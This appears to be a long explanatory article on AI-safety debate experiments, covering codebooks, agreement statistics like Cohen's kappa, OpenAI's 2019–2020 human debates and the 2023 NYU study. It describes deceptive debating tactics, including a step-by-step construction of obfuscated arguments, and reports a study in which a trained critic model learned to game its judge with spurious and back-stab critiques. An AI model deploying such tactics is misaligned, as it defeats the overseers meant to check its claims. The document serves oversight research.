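# How researchers label tactics and judge errors in debate transcripts

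## Debate transcripts, codebooks and measures of agreement

AI debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence on questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone. Two debaters argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems. In the proposal, two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, each trying only to win. A person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

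The proposal rests on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two agents, Alice and Bob, advise someone on a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason, so a good outcome needs debaters who find the decisive point and a judge who waits for it. Irving and colleagues said that whether real debaters and judges manage this is an empirical question.

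In experiments on debate, judges still choose the wrong answer some of the time. To find out why, researchers read the transcripts and label what they see. How they set up the labels strongly influences what they find.

### The debate and its baseline

Experimenters need to know which verdicts are wrong, so they usually choose questions with known answers and assign each debater an answer to defend. The honest debater is assigned the correct answer, and the dishonest debater an incorrect one. These names describe only the assignment, so an honest debater can still misread the evidence or even lie.

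The judge also has to lack some information that the debaters have. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates at New York University on reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The judge first gave a probability for each answer. Both debaters then wrote opening speeches without seeing each other's, after which the judge, debater A and debater B took turns until the judge chose to stop. Each speech could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted real quotes, so the judge could trust their wording, but not the debater's selection or interpretation of them.

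At each turn, the judge gave new probabilities for the answers, which the debaters saw. The judge could also ask questions, explain their reasoning or demand a response to a point. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability placed on that debater's own answer. Other experiments fix the number of rounds in advance, leave out the judge's questions, or use language models in some or all of the roles.

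To interpret judges' accuracy in debate, researchers usually compare it with their accuracy in consultancy, where the judge hears only one expert, who may be arguing for the wrong answer. In the New York experiment, the consultant had a 50% chance of being assigned the correct answer and got twice the space per turn, so that the judge saw as much text per round as in a debate. The difference in accuracy between the two protocols is an estimate of how much an opponent improves the judge's accuracy.

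A transcript from such a session contains the question and both answers, the speeches with their quotes, the judge's questions and comments, the probabilities after each round, and the verdict. It averages about 1,000 words. The probabilities are especially useful for explaining a wrong verdict, because they show which speech came just before the judge's view shifted. When an experiment records only a final choice, readers have to guess when that happened.

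Michael and colleagues found that judges were right in 84% of debates between people and in 74% of consultancies. These figures don't show why judges made errors. In the 16% of debates that judges got wrong, they might have overlooked a good argument, the honest debater might never have made one, or the question might have been defective. More training for judges would help only in the first case. The cause also matters for forecasts, because errors caused by clumsy honest debaters should become rarer as debaters improve, while errors caused by skilled deception may not.

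### What a codebook has to settle

A codebook is a written list of categories, with definitions and rules for applying them. A tag is one category applied to one transcript or passage. Researchers have to decide what a tag describes before they can count tags. Some codebooks list error causes, which are the reasons a verdict was wrong, whoever was at fault. Others list tactics, which are things a debater did to persuade the judge, whether or not they worked.

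Suppose the dishonest debater quotes half a sentence, the honest debater fails to supply the other half, and the judge, who could have asked for it, votes the wrong way. A coder labeling tactics only has to record "selective quotation". A coder labeling the causes of errors must decide whether the honest debater, the judge or both failed, and each of those labels implies a claim about what would have happened if that person had acted differently. Such claims can be hard to assess. Michael and colleagues found mistakes by the dishonest debater difficult to identify, because a coder would have to invent a better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

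The unit a coder tags can be a whole transcript, a speech or a single sentence. Smaller units show more precisely where something happened, but people have trouble agreeing on where a passage begins and ends. Artstein and Poesio report in their 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, that analysts who divide texts into segments mostly agree on the bulk of each segment but disagree on its exact edges.

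A study can use two units at once. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), a study of deception among AI agents, uses both the single message and the whole run. The agents play a game rather than debate. Four agents choose among four rooms, and only one agent knows which room is deadly. Three language models applied the codebook, labelling each message for its content alone, without knowing the sender's role, the deadly room or the outcome. Fixed rules then combined these labels with the record of the game to assign a single category to the informed agent's behaviour over the whole run.

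Keeping the outcome from coders is a sensible precaution, since anyone who knows that the honest debater lost will look for what that debater did wrong. Researchers could take the same precaution when coding tactics in debates, but not when coding the causes of errors, because coders must know that a verdict was wrong before they can explain why.

Codebooks also differ in how many labels they allow per transcript. Michael and colleagues allowed several because a wrong verdict can have several causes, so the percentages for their categories add up to well over 100. With only one label per transcript, the percentages add up to 100, but each coder has to choose a main cause, and two coders who noticed the same faults may choose different ones.

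Linguists who label dialogue have switched between allowing several labels per utterance and allowing only one. Artstein and Poesio describe a scheme called DAMSL that let coders mark several functions of an utterance separately. In one test, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, coders reached 0.76 for answers but only 0.15 for utterances that commit the speaker to a future action. Many researchers went back to one label per utterance, and a 42-tag scheme of that kind reached 0.80. The two schemes were tested on different material, so the number of labels may not explain the whole gap. Researchers who allow several tags still need to show agreement on each one, because a respectable average can hide a tag that coders apply almost at random.

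Some teams fix their categories before they read the transcripts, and others develop them as they read. Developing them while reading makes sense when nobody yet knows what goes wrong in debates, but it causes problems if the team also wants to show that its categories are reproducible. Artstein and Poesio summarise the conditions that Klaus Krippendorff, a theorist of content analysis, set for showing this: at least three coders, chosen by stated criteria, must work independently from written instructions fixed in advance. A team breaks these conditions if it adds rules during coding, settles hard cases by discussion, or relies on long-standing collaborators, who may agree because they know what the study is for rather than because the codebook is clear. A team can avoid this conflict by developing its categories on one batch of transcripts, freezing them, and testing them on another.

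Finally, a team must decide whether to read all the debates or only those the judge got wrong. Reading only the failures takes less work, but the team then cannot tell whether the same tactics were just as common in debates the judge got right.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The standard way to check labels is to have two people code the same transcripts separately and compare the results. If their tags differ widely, a count of tags mostly reflects who did the coding, and either at least one coder is wrong or the categories do not suit the material. Coders who agree can still be wrong, because they can share a prejudice.

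Percent agreement is the share of items to which two coders gave the same label. It is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because coders sometimes agree by chance. Two coders who choose at random between two labels will agree on about half the items, and with three labels on about a third, so a codebook with fewer categories can score higher even if its coders are no more reliable. Percent agreement also rises when one label is far more common than the others.

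Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. To calculate p_e, the share of items to which one coder gave a label is multiplied by the share to which the other did, and these products are added up across all labels. The denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance, and the numerator is the coders' actual improvement. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

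Studies with more than two coders often report Krippendorff's alpha instead. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of coders and with missing data, and it can give small disagreements less weight than large ones.

### Why rare tactics are hard to code

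Suppose two coders check 100 transcripts for one tactic and disagree on six. How good their agreement is depends on how common the tactic is.

| | Rare tactic | Common tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders mark it | 2 | 47 |
| Only coder A marks it | 3 | 3 |
| Only coder B marks it | 3 | 3 |
| Neither marks it | 92 | 47 |
| Percent agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Agreement expected by chance (p_e) | 0.905 | 0.50 |
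| Kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |

Observed agreement is 0.94 in both columns. In the left-hand column, each coder marks the tactic in 5 of 100 transcripts, so chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905 and kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.37. In the right-hand column, each coder marks it in 50, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.94 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.88.

Artstein and Poesio derive a formula that makes the difference easier to see. When both coders use a tag equally often, write d for the share of items that both tag and e for the share that only one particular coder tags. Then

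kappa = d / (d + e) − e / (1 − d − e)

The first term is the fraction of one coder's tags that the other coder confirmed, which is 2 out of 5 for the rare tactic and 47 out of 50 for the common one. The second term is small when the tag is rare, so kappa for a rare tactic is roughly equal to the first term.

The gap between percentage agreement and kappa can be larger than this. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, construct two cases with 90% agreement. Kappa is 0.80 when the two labels are equally common and −0.048 when one label makes up 95% of the data. Large gaps also occur in real data. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but a multi-rater version of kappa was 0.027. On five other items every rater gave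 the same rating throughout, so chance agreement was 100% and kappa was undefined because its formula divides by zero. Kappa will also be undefined for a tactic that no coder ever finds.

Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault in kappa. Di Eugenio and Glass would like to say that the coders in both of their cases agree substantially, and they recommend reporting kappa alongside 2p_o − 1, which ignores how common each label is. This figure is 0.88 for both columns of the table. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* (2024) relays another complaint, that kappa's correction for chance assumes coders always guess, which real coders do not, and that kappa therefore tends to understate agreement on rare categories. Artstein and Poesio defend the low values. They see reliability as the ability to tell categories apart, and they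 argue that coders can agree very often without that ability when nearly everything falls into one category.

For tactics in debates, their argument is stronger. The two conscientious coders agreed with each other on 94% of the transcripts. A third coder who tagged nothing, perhaps without reading any transcripts, would agree with either of them on 95%, but with a kappa of exactly 0.

The estimate of how often a tactic occurs can look stable even when kappa is low. Both coders in the left-hand column would report that the tactic occurs in 5% of debates, but they disagree about which debates. Eight transcripts have the tag from at least one coder, and only two have it from both. Any finding that depends on which transcripts have the tag, such as whether the tactic is associated with wrong verdicts, could change with the coder.

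Kappa is also sensitive to small changes when a tactic is rare. If the two coders had overlapped on three of their five rare transcripts instead of two, kappa would have been 0.58. If they had overlapped on one, it would have been 0.16. The same shift of one transcript in the right-hand column moves kappa by only 0.04. Artstein and Poesio report one of Krippendorff's rules, that a sample should be large enough for each category to yield at least five agreements by chance. For a tactic that appears in 5% of transcripts, that means 2,000 transcripts. Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies in total. Coders can instead select a sample in which the tactic is more common, but the kappa from that sample will not apply to the full set.

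The choice of unit also affects how common a tactic appears. A tactic that occurs once in half of all debates is common if the coder tags transcripts, but if the coder tags sentences and each debate has 40, it appears in little more than 1% of the units. When a codebook has many tags, a single overall coefficient can hide poor agreement on some of them. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, a 2025 paper that extends kappa to items with several labels, recommends checking the value for each category separately.

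### How high is high enough

Computational linguists have mostly followed a scale taken from Krippendorff's early work. Researchers may draw definite conclusions when agreement is 0.8 or above, only tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.8, and none below 0.67. Medical researchers often prefer the more lenient bands that Landis and Koch published in 1977, where 0.2 to 0.4 is "fair", 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate", 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Agreement on the rare tactic above was 0.37, which is "fair" in Landis and Koch's bands but too low to support any conclusion on Krippendorff's scale.

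Neither scale has much justification. Landis and Koch stated that their bands were arbitrary, as *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* notes before using them. Krippendorff proposed the 0.67 cutoff very cautiously and later called even 0.8 a low standard. After reviewing a decade of practice, Artstein and Poesio describe choosing an adequate level of agreement as "little more than a black art". It seems reasonable to require higher agreement for a tag that supports a study's main finding than for one used to pick out examples.

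Kappa can also rise when one coder is stricter than the other, even if the number of items they agree on stays the same. Di Eugenio and Glass compare two pairs of coders who each agree on 65 items out of 100. When the two coders use each label at similar rates, kappa is 0.27. When one coder applies a label to 75 items and the other applies it to only 40, kappa rises to 0.42, because coders whose rates differ this much would agree less often by chance. Coefficients that pool the coders' rates, such as alpha, stay at about 0.27 in both cases. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooled coefficients for testing whether a codebook is reproducible, but note that the difference between the two kinds of coefficient is usually small and shrinks as the number of coders grows.

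Casey and colleagues report several of these measures. Three people classified 24 of the 392 runs of the game, and alpha among them was 0.71, which falls in Krippendorff's tentative range. They agreed with the automatic classifier 75%, 96% and 83% of the time, with kappas of 0.67, 0.95 and 0.78. The researchers then merged the categories into three families (honest, mixed and deceptive) and compared again. The third person's agreement rose to 88%, but their kappa dropped to 0.72 because chance agreement is higher with fewer categories, so the percentages alone would make merging look like an improvement.

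They also looked at where the disagreements occurred. Artstein, in a separate chapter on annotation, recommends using agreement studies this way, to explore the data as well as to pass or fail a scheme. Most of the disagreements involved two rules in the codebook. One concerned who had first proposed a plan that sent another agent into the deadly room, and the other concerned whether a deceptive act still counted if the agent gave a warning afterwards.

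## OpenAI's debates of 2019: dishonest tactics named but not counted

In 2019 language models could not yet sustain a debate worth judging, so researchers at OpenAI had people play the debaters. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an OpenAI paper from that February, had argued for this and warned that the human debaters would have to lie well. An honest debater who beats a clumsy liar shows little about what would happen against a trained AI system, and experts in a subject may have practice only in telling the truth about it.

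A debate can also fail because the judge misunderstands the question. This happened in an informal trial on a question in theoretical computer science, where the layperson who sat in on the debate picked the dishonest debater. The honest debater did not know what the layperson was thinking and never corrected the mistake. Someone searching that transcript for dishonest tactics might have found several and still missed why the verdict was wrong.

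### Running debates until they fail

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the project that followed in the second half of 2019. The researchers took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to choose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

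OpenAI's team wanted puzzles that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos settled what happens, but nobody on the team could explain why. Other questions looked promising until someone wrote the dishonest case and found it reasonable. Without this check, the team could have mistaken a badly worded question for a successful deception.

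The team ran debates in a loop. If the honest debater kept winning, they looked for harder questions and more devious opponents. If not, they tried to state exactly what had gone wrong, with an example or a theoretical description, and changed the rules to prevent it.

The team's original plan was more conventional. Debaters would alternate statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, would judge the transcripts. The team would then compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the correct or an incorrect answer.

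Barnes and colleagues gave this up partly because the workers rushed, even after screening. But better judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task, did not get reliable results either. A statistical comparison might have shown debate beating a baseline by a few points, but the team wanted honesty to have a systematic advantage. They wanted judges to be right almost always, and participants to feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. They could check this standard much more quickly, and they already expected their current rules to fail it.

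That is a sensible way to fix rules, since there is little point in precisely measuring the flaws of a design about to be replaced. But another team cannot check how the participants felt, and the write-up does not give the number of debates or the share that judges got right. In 2021 Barnes told Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for this work.

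### The tactics they named

In a debate, the honest debater is supposed to find the flawed part of the opposing argument and press on it until the judge has only a small claim to assess. In the early free-text debates, dishonest debaters often prevented this by **evasion**. They ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or complained that they were too vague to answer, and judges lost track of which objections anyone had addressed. Closer reading would not necessarily have helped because, as Barnes explained to Filan, a layperson who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake does not know which accusation to pursue.

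Dishonest debaters also gained **control of the framework**. They divided the problem up in a misleading way, then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer under that division. The honest debater had no false statement to point to, and debates seemed to go worse when the honest side could only attack the other side's case instead of building its own. Barnes and colleagues describe this pattern without a worked example. They also mention a smaller-scale tactic, control of the "narrative flow", in which a debater steers the conversation away from a weak point. Framing was still a concern after the project ended, and it was one reason Michael and colleagues hid each debater's opening speech from the other.

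A debater who **shifts the meaning of a claim** argues that X is true and that X implies Y, so Y is true. But X is ambiguous. On one reading it is true but does not imply Y, and on the other it implies Y but is false. The debater uses the first reading when the opponent challenges X, and the second when the opponent challenges the step from X to Y.

In one of the physics debates, the dishonest debater said that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. This argument switches between two meanings of "the iceberg". The displacement of the remaining ice does increase, but that does not make the water spill. The water would spill if the combined displacement of the ice and air increased, but it does not. The honest debater had little space to ask which meaning was intended or explain the switch, and neither approach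 worked reliably.

This tactic would be hard to code. Honest debaters also say ambiguous things, so the team could not simply have judges punish ambiguity. A coder would have to compare at least two passages to show that the meaning had changed. Under the team's later rules, each round followed only one disputed claim, so a transcript might contain a defence of X or of the step to Y, but not both. The coder would have to guess how the debater would have defended the other.

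The last tactic was to present **an argument too large or confusing for either debater to check**. The rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. Barnes ran into this problem while arguing both sides of a puzzle about whether one of two pipes squirts water farther. Without friction, both had to squirt equally far, or someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the error.

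A transcript of such a debate shows only that the honest debater found no flaw, not whether any debater of similar ability could have found one. Someone labeling tactics might say the dishonest debater made an uncheckable argument, while someone labeling the causes of errors might blame the honest debater's weak rebuttal.

### One reply, several labels

An exchange about icebergs in the write-up shows how these labels overlap. The honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same after the ice melted if the ice's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what it meant for the density to vary, and whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant. The dishonest debater then asked why the honest debater had given the same answer for two cases, labelled A and W, with different densities.

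According to Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater did not want to answer, feigned confusion to play for time, and added the counter-question to control the flow of the debate. The physics supports this interpretation, because the dishonest debater could have answered without any clarification. Floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight, so the water level stays the same however the ice's density varies. But answering might have weakened the dishonest debater's case, because the honest debater could then have treated an air bubble as just another variation in density.

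Evasion fits both the request for clarification and the counter-question, which takes the place of an answer. Control of the flow also fits the counter-question. Because both labels fit that one sentence, a codebook that allows only one label per reply, or even one per sentence, would force an arbitrary choice. Control of the framework fits poorly because the dishonest debater had not proposed a way to divide up the problem. The reply also doesn't shift the meaning of an earlier claim.

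It is harder to establish that the confusion was feigned, because an honest debater worried about ambiguity might ask the same question. The team knew which debater was arguing for the wrong answer, and coders who also knew might label a question as stalling if that debater asked it but as clarification if the other did. Coders who didn't know would need a rule they could apply to both debaters, such as whether the original question could be answered as worded.

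### What the list can support

People trying to win debates came up with these tactics, so the list is more informative than one made by imagining what a liar might do. In August 2020 Barnes advertised for outsiders "very good at argumentation and deception" to play dishonest debaters against trained honest ones. If they exposed no fault in the debate rules, the team would probably recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. How often each tactic appeared hardly mattered for this purpose, because the team wanted rules that would withstand the most devious strategy anyone could find, and a single strategy that reliably won would show that the rules were inadequate.

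The same method cannot show how common a tactic was. The team kept changing the rules, so there was no stable set of debates in which to count tactics, and each change altered which tactics were worth using. For instance, ambiguity became a particular problem once the team made each round focus on one narrow claim. A tactic's place in the list therefore reflects which problems the team had already tackled more than how often debaters used it.

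The write-up also reports no independent coding, so agreement between coders cannot be assessed. The people who named the tactics had designed the rules, and at least one of them had also played in the debates. They did not compare the debates that the dishonest side won with those it lost, so we cannot tell from their list whether any tactic was associated with wrong verdicts. Later studies, beginning with that of Michael and colleagues, count the causes of wrong verdicts.

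Researchers still find tactics by reading transcripts. In *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift* (2026), one language model proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems, another criticised them, and a third judged. As training went on, the judge rejected correct solutions increasingly often. The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language, which the researchers called a "spurious-critique" strategy. In a version with more turns, the critic first agreed that the solution was correct and then attacked it in the final turn, a "back-stab" strategy. The researchers did not count either tactic, but they tracked how often the judge rejected correct solutions, so they could at least see the failure grow. They ask whether fixing such problems one by one will turn into "whack-a-mole", and the same question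 applies to the loop of 2019.

### The list in 2020

The list had grown by December 2020. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes the problems below, which are matched here to their closest counterparts from 2019.

| 2019 | 2020 | What the label describes |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion; control of the flow | Evasiveness | A tactic |
| Control of the framework | Misleading implications | A tactic |
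| Shifting the meaning of a claim | Ambiguity | A tactic |
| Arguments too large to check | Obfuscated arguments | A tactic |
| None | Looping | A tactic that one rule made possible |
| None | Unclear truth values, probabilities, dependent answers | Faults in how the game posed or scored claims |

Looping means repeatedly returning to the same question so that the debate never ends. This was possible only because the rules sometimes let the dishonest debater choose which claim to pursue. The entry on probabilities describes a fault in scoring. If the right probability for a claim is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, a rule that rewards whoever came closer to the outcome will favour the dishonest debater 98% of the time. A codebook would have to separate such faults from tactics, since debaters can benefit from them without doing anything clever.

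Barnes and Christiano list inattentive judges separately, as a practical problem. They accepted only judges who correctly answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This screening prevents some judge errors, so the remaining failures will tend to look as if the debaters caused them.

OpenAI's researchers had rule changes for every problem in the table except obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but only a few of the many steps are false and neither debater knows which. The 2019 write-up had already described arguments that nobody could check. The update added that dishonest debaters could often construct them on purpose, in ordinary language, and make them look like honest arguments.

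An example from formal logic shows how. Suppose F is false, and the dishonest debater picks a claim A that has a 50% chance of being true. The argument for F is then

1. A
2. If A, then F

Exactly one of these steps is false. It is step 2 if A is true and step 1 if A is false. An honest debater who knows that F is false but knows nothing about A cannot tell which step to attack. The dishonest debater can then defend each step P by picking another uncertain claim B and asserting "if B, then P" and "if (if B, then P), then P". When P is false, exactly one of the new claims is false, and when P is true, both are true. After ten rounds of splitting, only one of the 1,024 claims is false, so a judge who checks one at random has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong.

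A judge cannot identify such arguments by length alone, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano show an honest argument tree that had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. At the ends of its branches, the debaters' probabilities were at most about as far apart as 100% and 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

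The problem has greatly influenced theory. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes it as a major obstacle to designing provably correct protocols, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer a protocol that mitigates it under certain stability assumptions. There is less evidence from human debates. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had studied, but Barnes told Filan that the team had only "eyeballed" their examples and had not robustly shown by experiment that the tactic works. Barnes and Christiano also found its benefit less obvious in free-text debates, because dishonest debaters there could already use ambiguity, change the subject or deliberately misread their opponents.

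## The New York University study of 2023: fifteen tags for wrong verdicts

OpenAI's team had named dishonest debaters' tactics but had not counted them. Michael and colleagues, whose paper appeared in November 2023, took every debate between people in which the judge chose the wrong answer, tagged it with the errors that led to that choice, and counted the tags.

### The experiment

The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The researchers kept only questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the text and that all readers got right with unlimited time. They also dropped questions that could be answered from one or two sentences of context, because a debater could win those with a single quotation. The dishonest debater defended the wrong answer that earlier readers had most often picked as the best distractor.

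The stories averaged 27,700 characters, and the average debate between people revealed 3.5% of the story. Judges rarely began with a view about the answer; in 91% of debates, their opening probabilities were between 45% and 55%.

Nineteen people shared the roles of debater and judge. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's competitive debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. Judges' accuracy was 84% across 154 debates and 74% across 96 consultancies. If the two protocols were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a gap of the same size among people judging claims about COVID-19, who were right 70.1% of the time after an AI debate and 60.0% after a consultancy.

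Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies 4.0. Judges chose when to stop, so the codebook can treat stopping too soon as a judge's error, which would be impossible if the experimenters had fixed the number of rounds.

Michael and colleagues also ran 163 sessions in which GPT-4, then a leading language model, played the debaters or the consultant. Judges were right in 78% of those debates and 80% of those consultancies. The team did not tag the errors. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it argued poorly for wrong answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used much newer models in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and found that debate beat its baselines once the judging model was capable enough.

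### Four families of error

The codebook has fifteen tags in four families. The percentages below are the published ones. The counts in brackets are inferred from them.

| Family | Tag | Meaning | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Bad question | The question presupposes something false, or the marked answer is plainly wrong | 13% (3) | 4% (1) |
| Judge | Inattentiveness | The judge misses a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% (9) | 20% (5) |
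| Judge | Misled by intuition | The dishonest debater plays to a false intuition of the judge's | 29% (7) | 24% (6) |
| Judge | Ended too early | The judge stops after one round | 25% (6) | 8% (2) |
| Judge | Misinterpreted question | The judge misreads the question | 17% (4) | 4% (1) |
| Judge | Overweights honest debater style | The judge decides on superficial behaviour | 13% (3) | 8% (2) |
| Judge | Last-minute swing | The judge changes sides and stops at once | 8% (2) | 4% (1) |
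| Judge | Bias/pathos | Rhetoric and style persuade the judge | 8% (2) | 8% (2) |
| Judge | Cannot extract key evidence | The judge fails to get it out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% (13) |
| Honest debater | Suboptimal evidence use | The debater leaves out important evidence when it matters | 46% (11) | 20% (5) |
| Honest debater | Lies | The debater says something false and gets caught | 8% (2) | 4% (1) |
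| Honest debater | Debate is confusing | Even an attentive judge would struggle to follow | 4% (1) | 4% (1) |
| Honest debater | Lack of clash | The debater does not answer the opponent | 21% (5) | 0% |
| Subtle | Focuses on semantics | The question turns on slight differences in meaning | 8% (2) | 0% |
| Subtle | Correct answer is implicit | The answer needs large inferences or guesses beyond the text | 4% (1) | 8% (2) |

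**Data.** Bad questions probably caused more of the wrong verdicts than the table shows. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the marked answer was really correct, and about 13% of the ratings were "disputable" or worse. The researchers estimated from these ratings that even an expert could reach only about 92.5% accuracy. At that rate, an expert would get about 12 of the 154 debates wrong, but the coders blamed the question in only three. The estimate may be too low, since debaters can often guess which answer the question writer had in mind. If it is right, some of the verdicts that the coders attributed to human mistakes were arguable.

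More than half of the tags describe judge errors, so the judge family will tend to have the highest total, even though the most common single tag in debates belongs to the honest debater. Two of the judge tags, "decides on superficial behaviour" and "rhetoric and style persuade", are hard to tell apart because both could describe the same judge, and their one-line definitions include no rule for choosing between them.

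Michael and colleagues thought the timing errors would be easy to fix. In eight of the wrong debates, a third of the total, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so the researchers proposed making judges wait at least one more round in both cases. If that had corrected all eight verdicts, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. This estimate is optimistic because some of those debates may have had other faults that another round would not have fixed. The researchers did not report how many correct verdicts came after a single round, so it is unclear how risky stopping early was.

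Bowman (2023), who co-wrote the study, sounded less hopeful a month later in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk at an alignment workshop. Bowman pointed out that the students had practised for several hours a week over several months, yet judges had still confidently chosen the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions, and saw no easy way to make the method really robust. Those confident errors amount to about ten of the 154 debates, so the judge was not confident in more than half of the 24 debates that were judged wrongly. The error table gives equal weight to a judge who leaned slightly the wrong way and one who was 99% sure.

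In consultancies, the most common tag by far was the judge's failure to extract key evidence. Two published transcripts on the same question show how this happened. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story, sells ammunition to two Cubans, and the correct answer is that he wanted to use them as scapegoats. In the debate, the honest debater quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice taken from the Cubans in a stolen car, and the judge ended 99% sure of the correct answer. In the consultancy, the consultant argued for the wrong answer, that Pashkov wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. The judge asked what evidence a dishonest debater would use for the other answer, and later asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story. The consultant cooperated with each request but never mentioned the planted invoice. The judge assigned a 60% probability to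 the wrong answer, while suspecting that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

It is debatable whether the judges or the debaters were at fault. The table puts this error in the judge family, but in the paper's abstract Michael and colleagues attribute the same 52% to debaters "obfuscating the relevant evidence". They expect the problem to get worse as consultants become more skilled, which makes sense if the cause is deception, whereas they could hope to fix careless judging with training.

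Poor use of evidence by the honest debater was the most common tag in debates that the judge got wrong. The researchers found this encouraging, because better debaters should make the mistake less often. They added that dishonest debaters would improve too, so the net effect needs testing. The tag also depends on the task, since these debates were almost entirely about finding the right line to quote. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) noted as a caveat that the study covered only one domain.

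The tag for lies by the honest debater also covers unintentional mistakes. Two published debates fit the tag, the most that its 8% share allows. In one, the honest debater misread the story and said a cache of emeralds was on Jupiter. The opponent quoted the line placing it on Mars, and the judge voted for the opponent "just for that fact alone". In the other, the honest debater lied on purpose, apparently about who had shot one of the characters, and the judge ended 99% sure of the wrong answer. A codebook for tactics would have to distinguish mistakes from deliberate lies.

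**Subtle.** The last two tags don't assign fault to anyone. They cover questions that depend on subtle differences in meaning or on guesses beyond the text, and together they make up three of the tags on debates with wrong verdicts.

### Recovering the counts

Michael and colleagues printed percentages without counts, but the counts can be worked out. An accuracy of 84% in 154 debates means 24 or 25 wrong verdicts. One tag in the debate column is listed at 46%, which is 11 out of 24 but isn't possible out of 25, so the number must be 24. Every other percentage in the column fits. An accuracy of 74% in 96 consultancies means 25 wrong verdicts, and every percentage in that column is a multiple of four, as it should be with 25. On these counts, the coders applied 58 tags to the 24 debates, or about 2.4 each, and 42 tags to the 25 consultancies, or about 1.7 each.

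Such small numbers leave a lot of room for chance. A standard way to show how much is the Wilson interval, which gives a range of plausible underlying rates. For a tag found in a share p of n transcripts, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Tag | Count | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal evidence use | 11 of 24 | 28–65% |
| Inattentiveness | 9 of 24 | 21–57% |
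| Misled by intuition | 7 of 24 | 15–49% |
| Ended too early | 6 of 24 | 12–45% |
| Lack of clash | 5 of 24 | 9–40% |
| Debate is confusing | 1 of 24 | 1–20% |
| Cannot extract key evidence | 13 of 25 consultancies | 33–70% |

The intervals treat the wrong verdicts as independent. They were not quite independent, because the team sometimes held several debates on the same story or question, so the real uncertainty may be somewhat larger. The intervals also don't account for any disagreement between coders.

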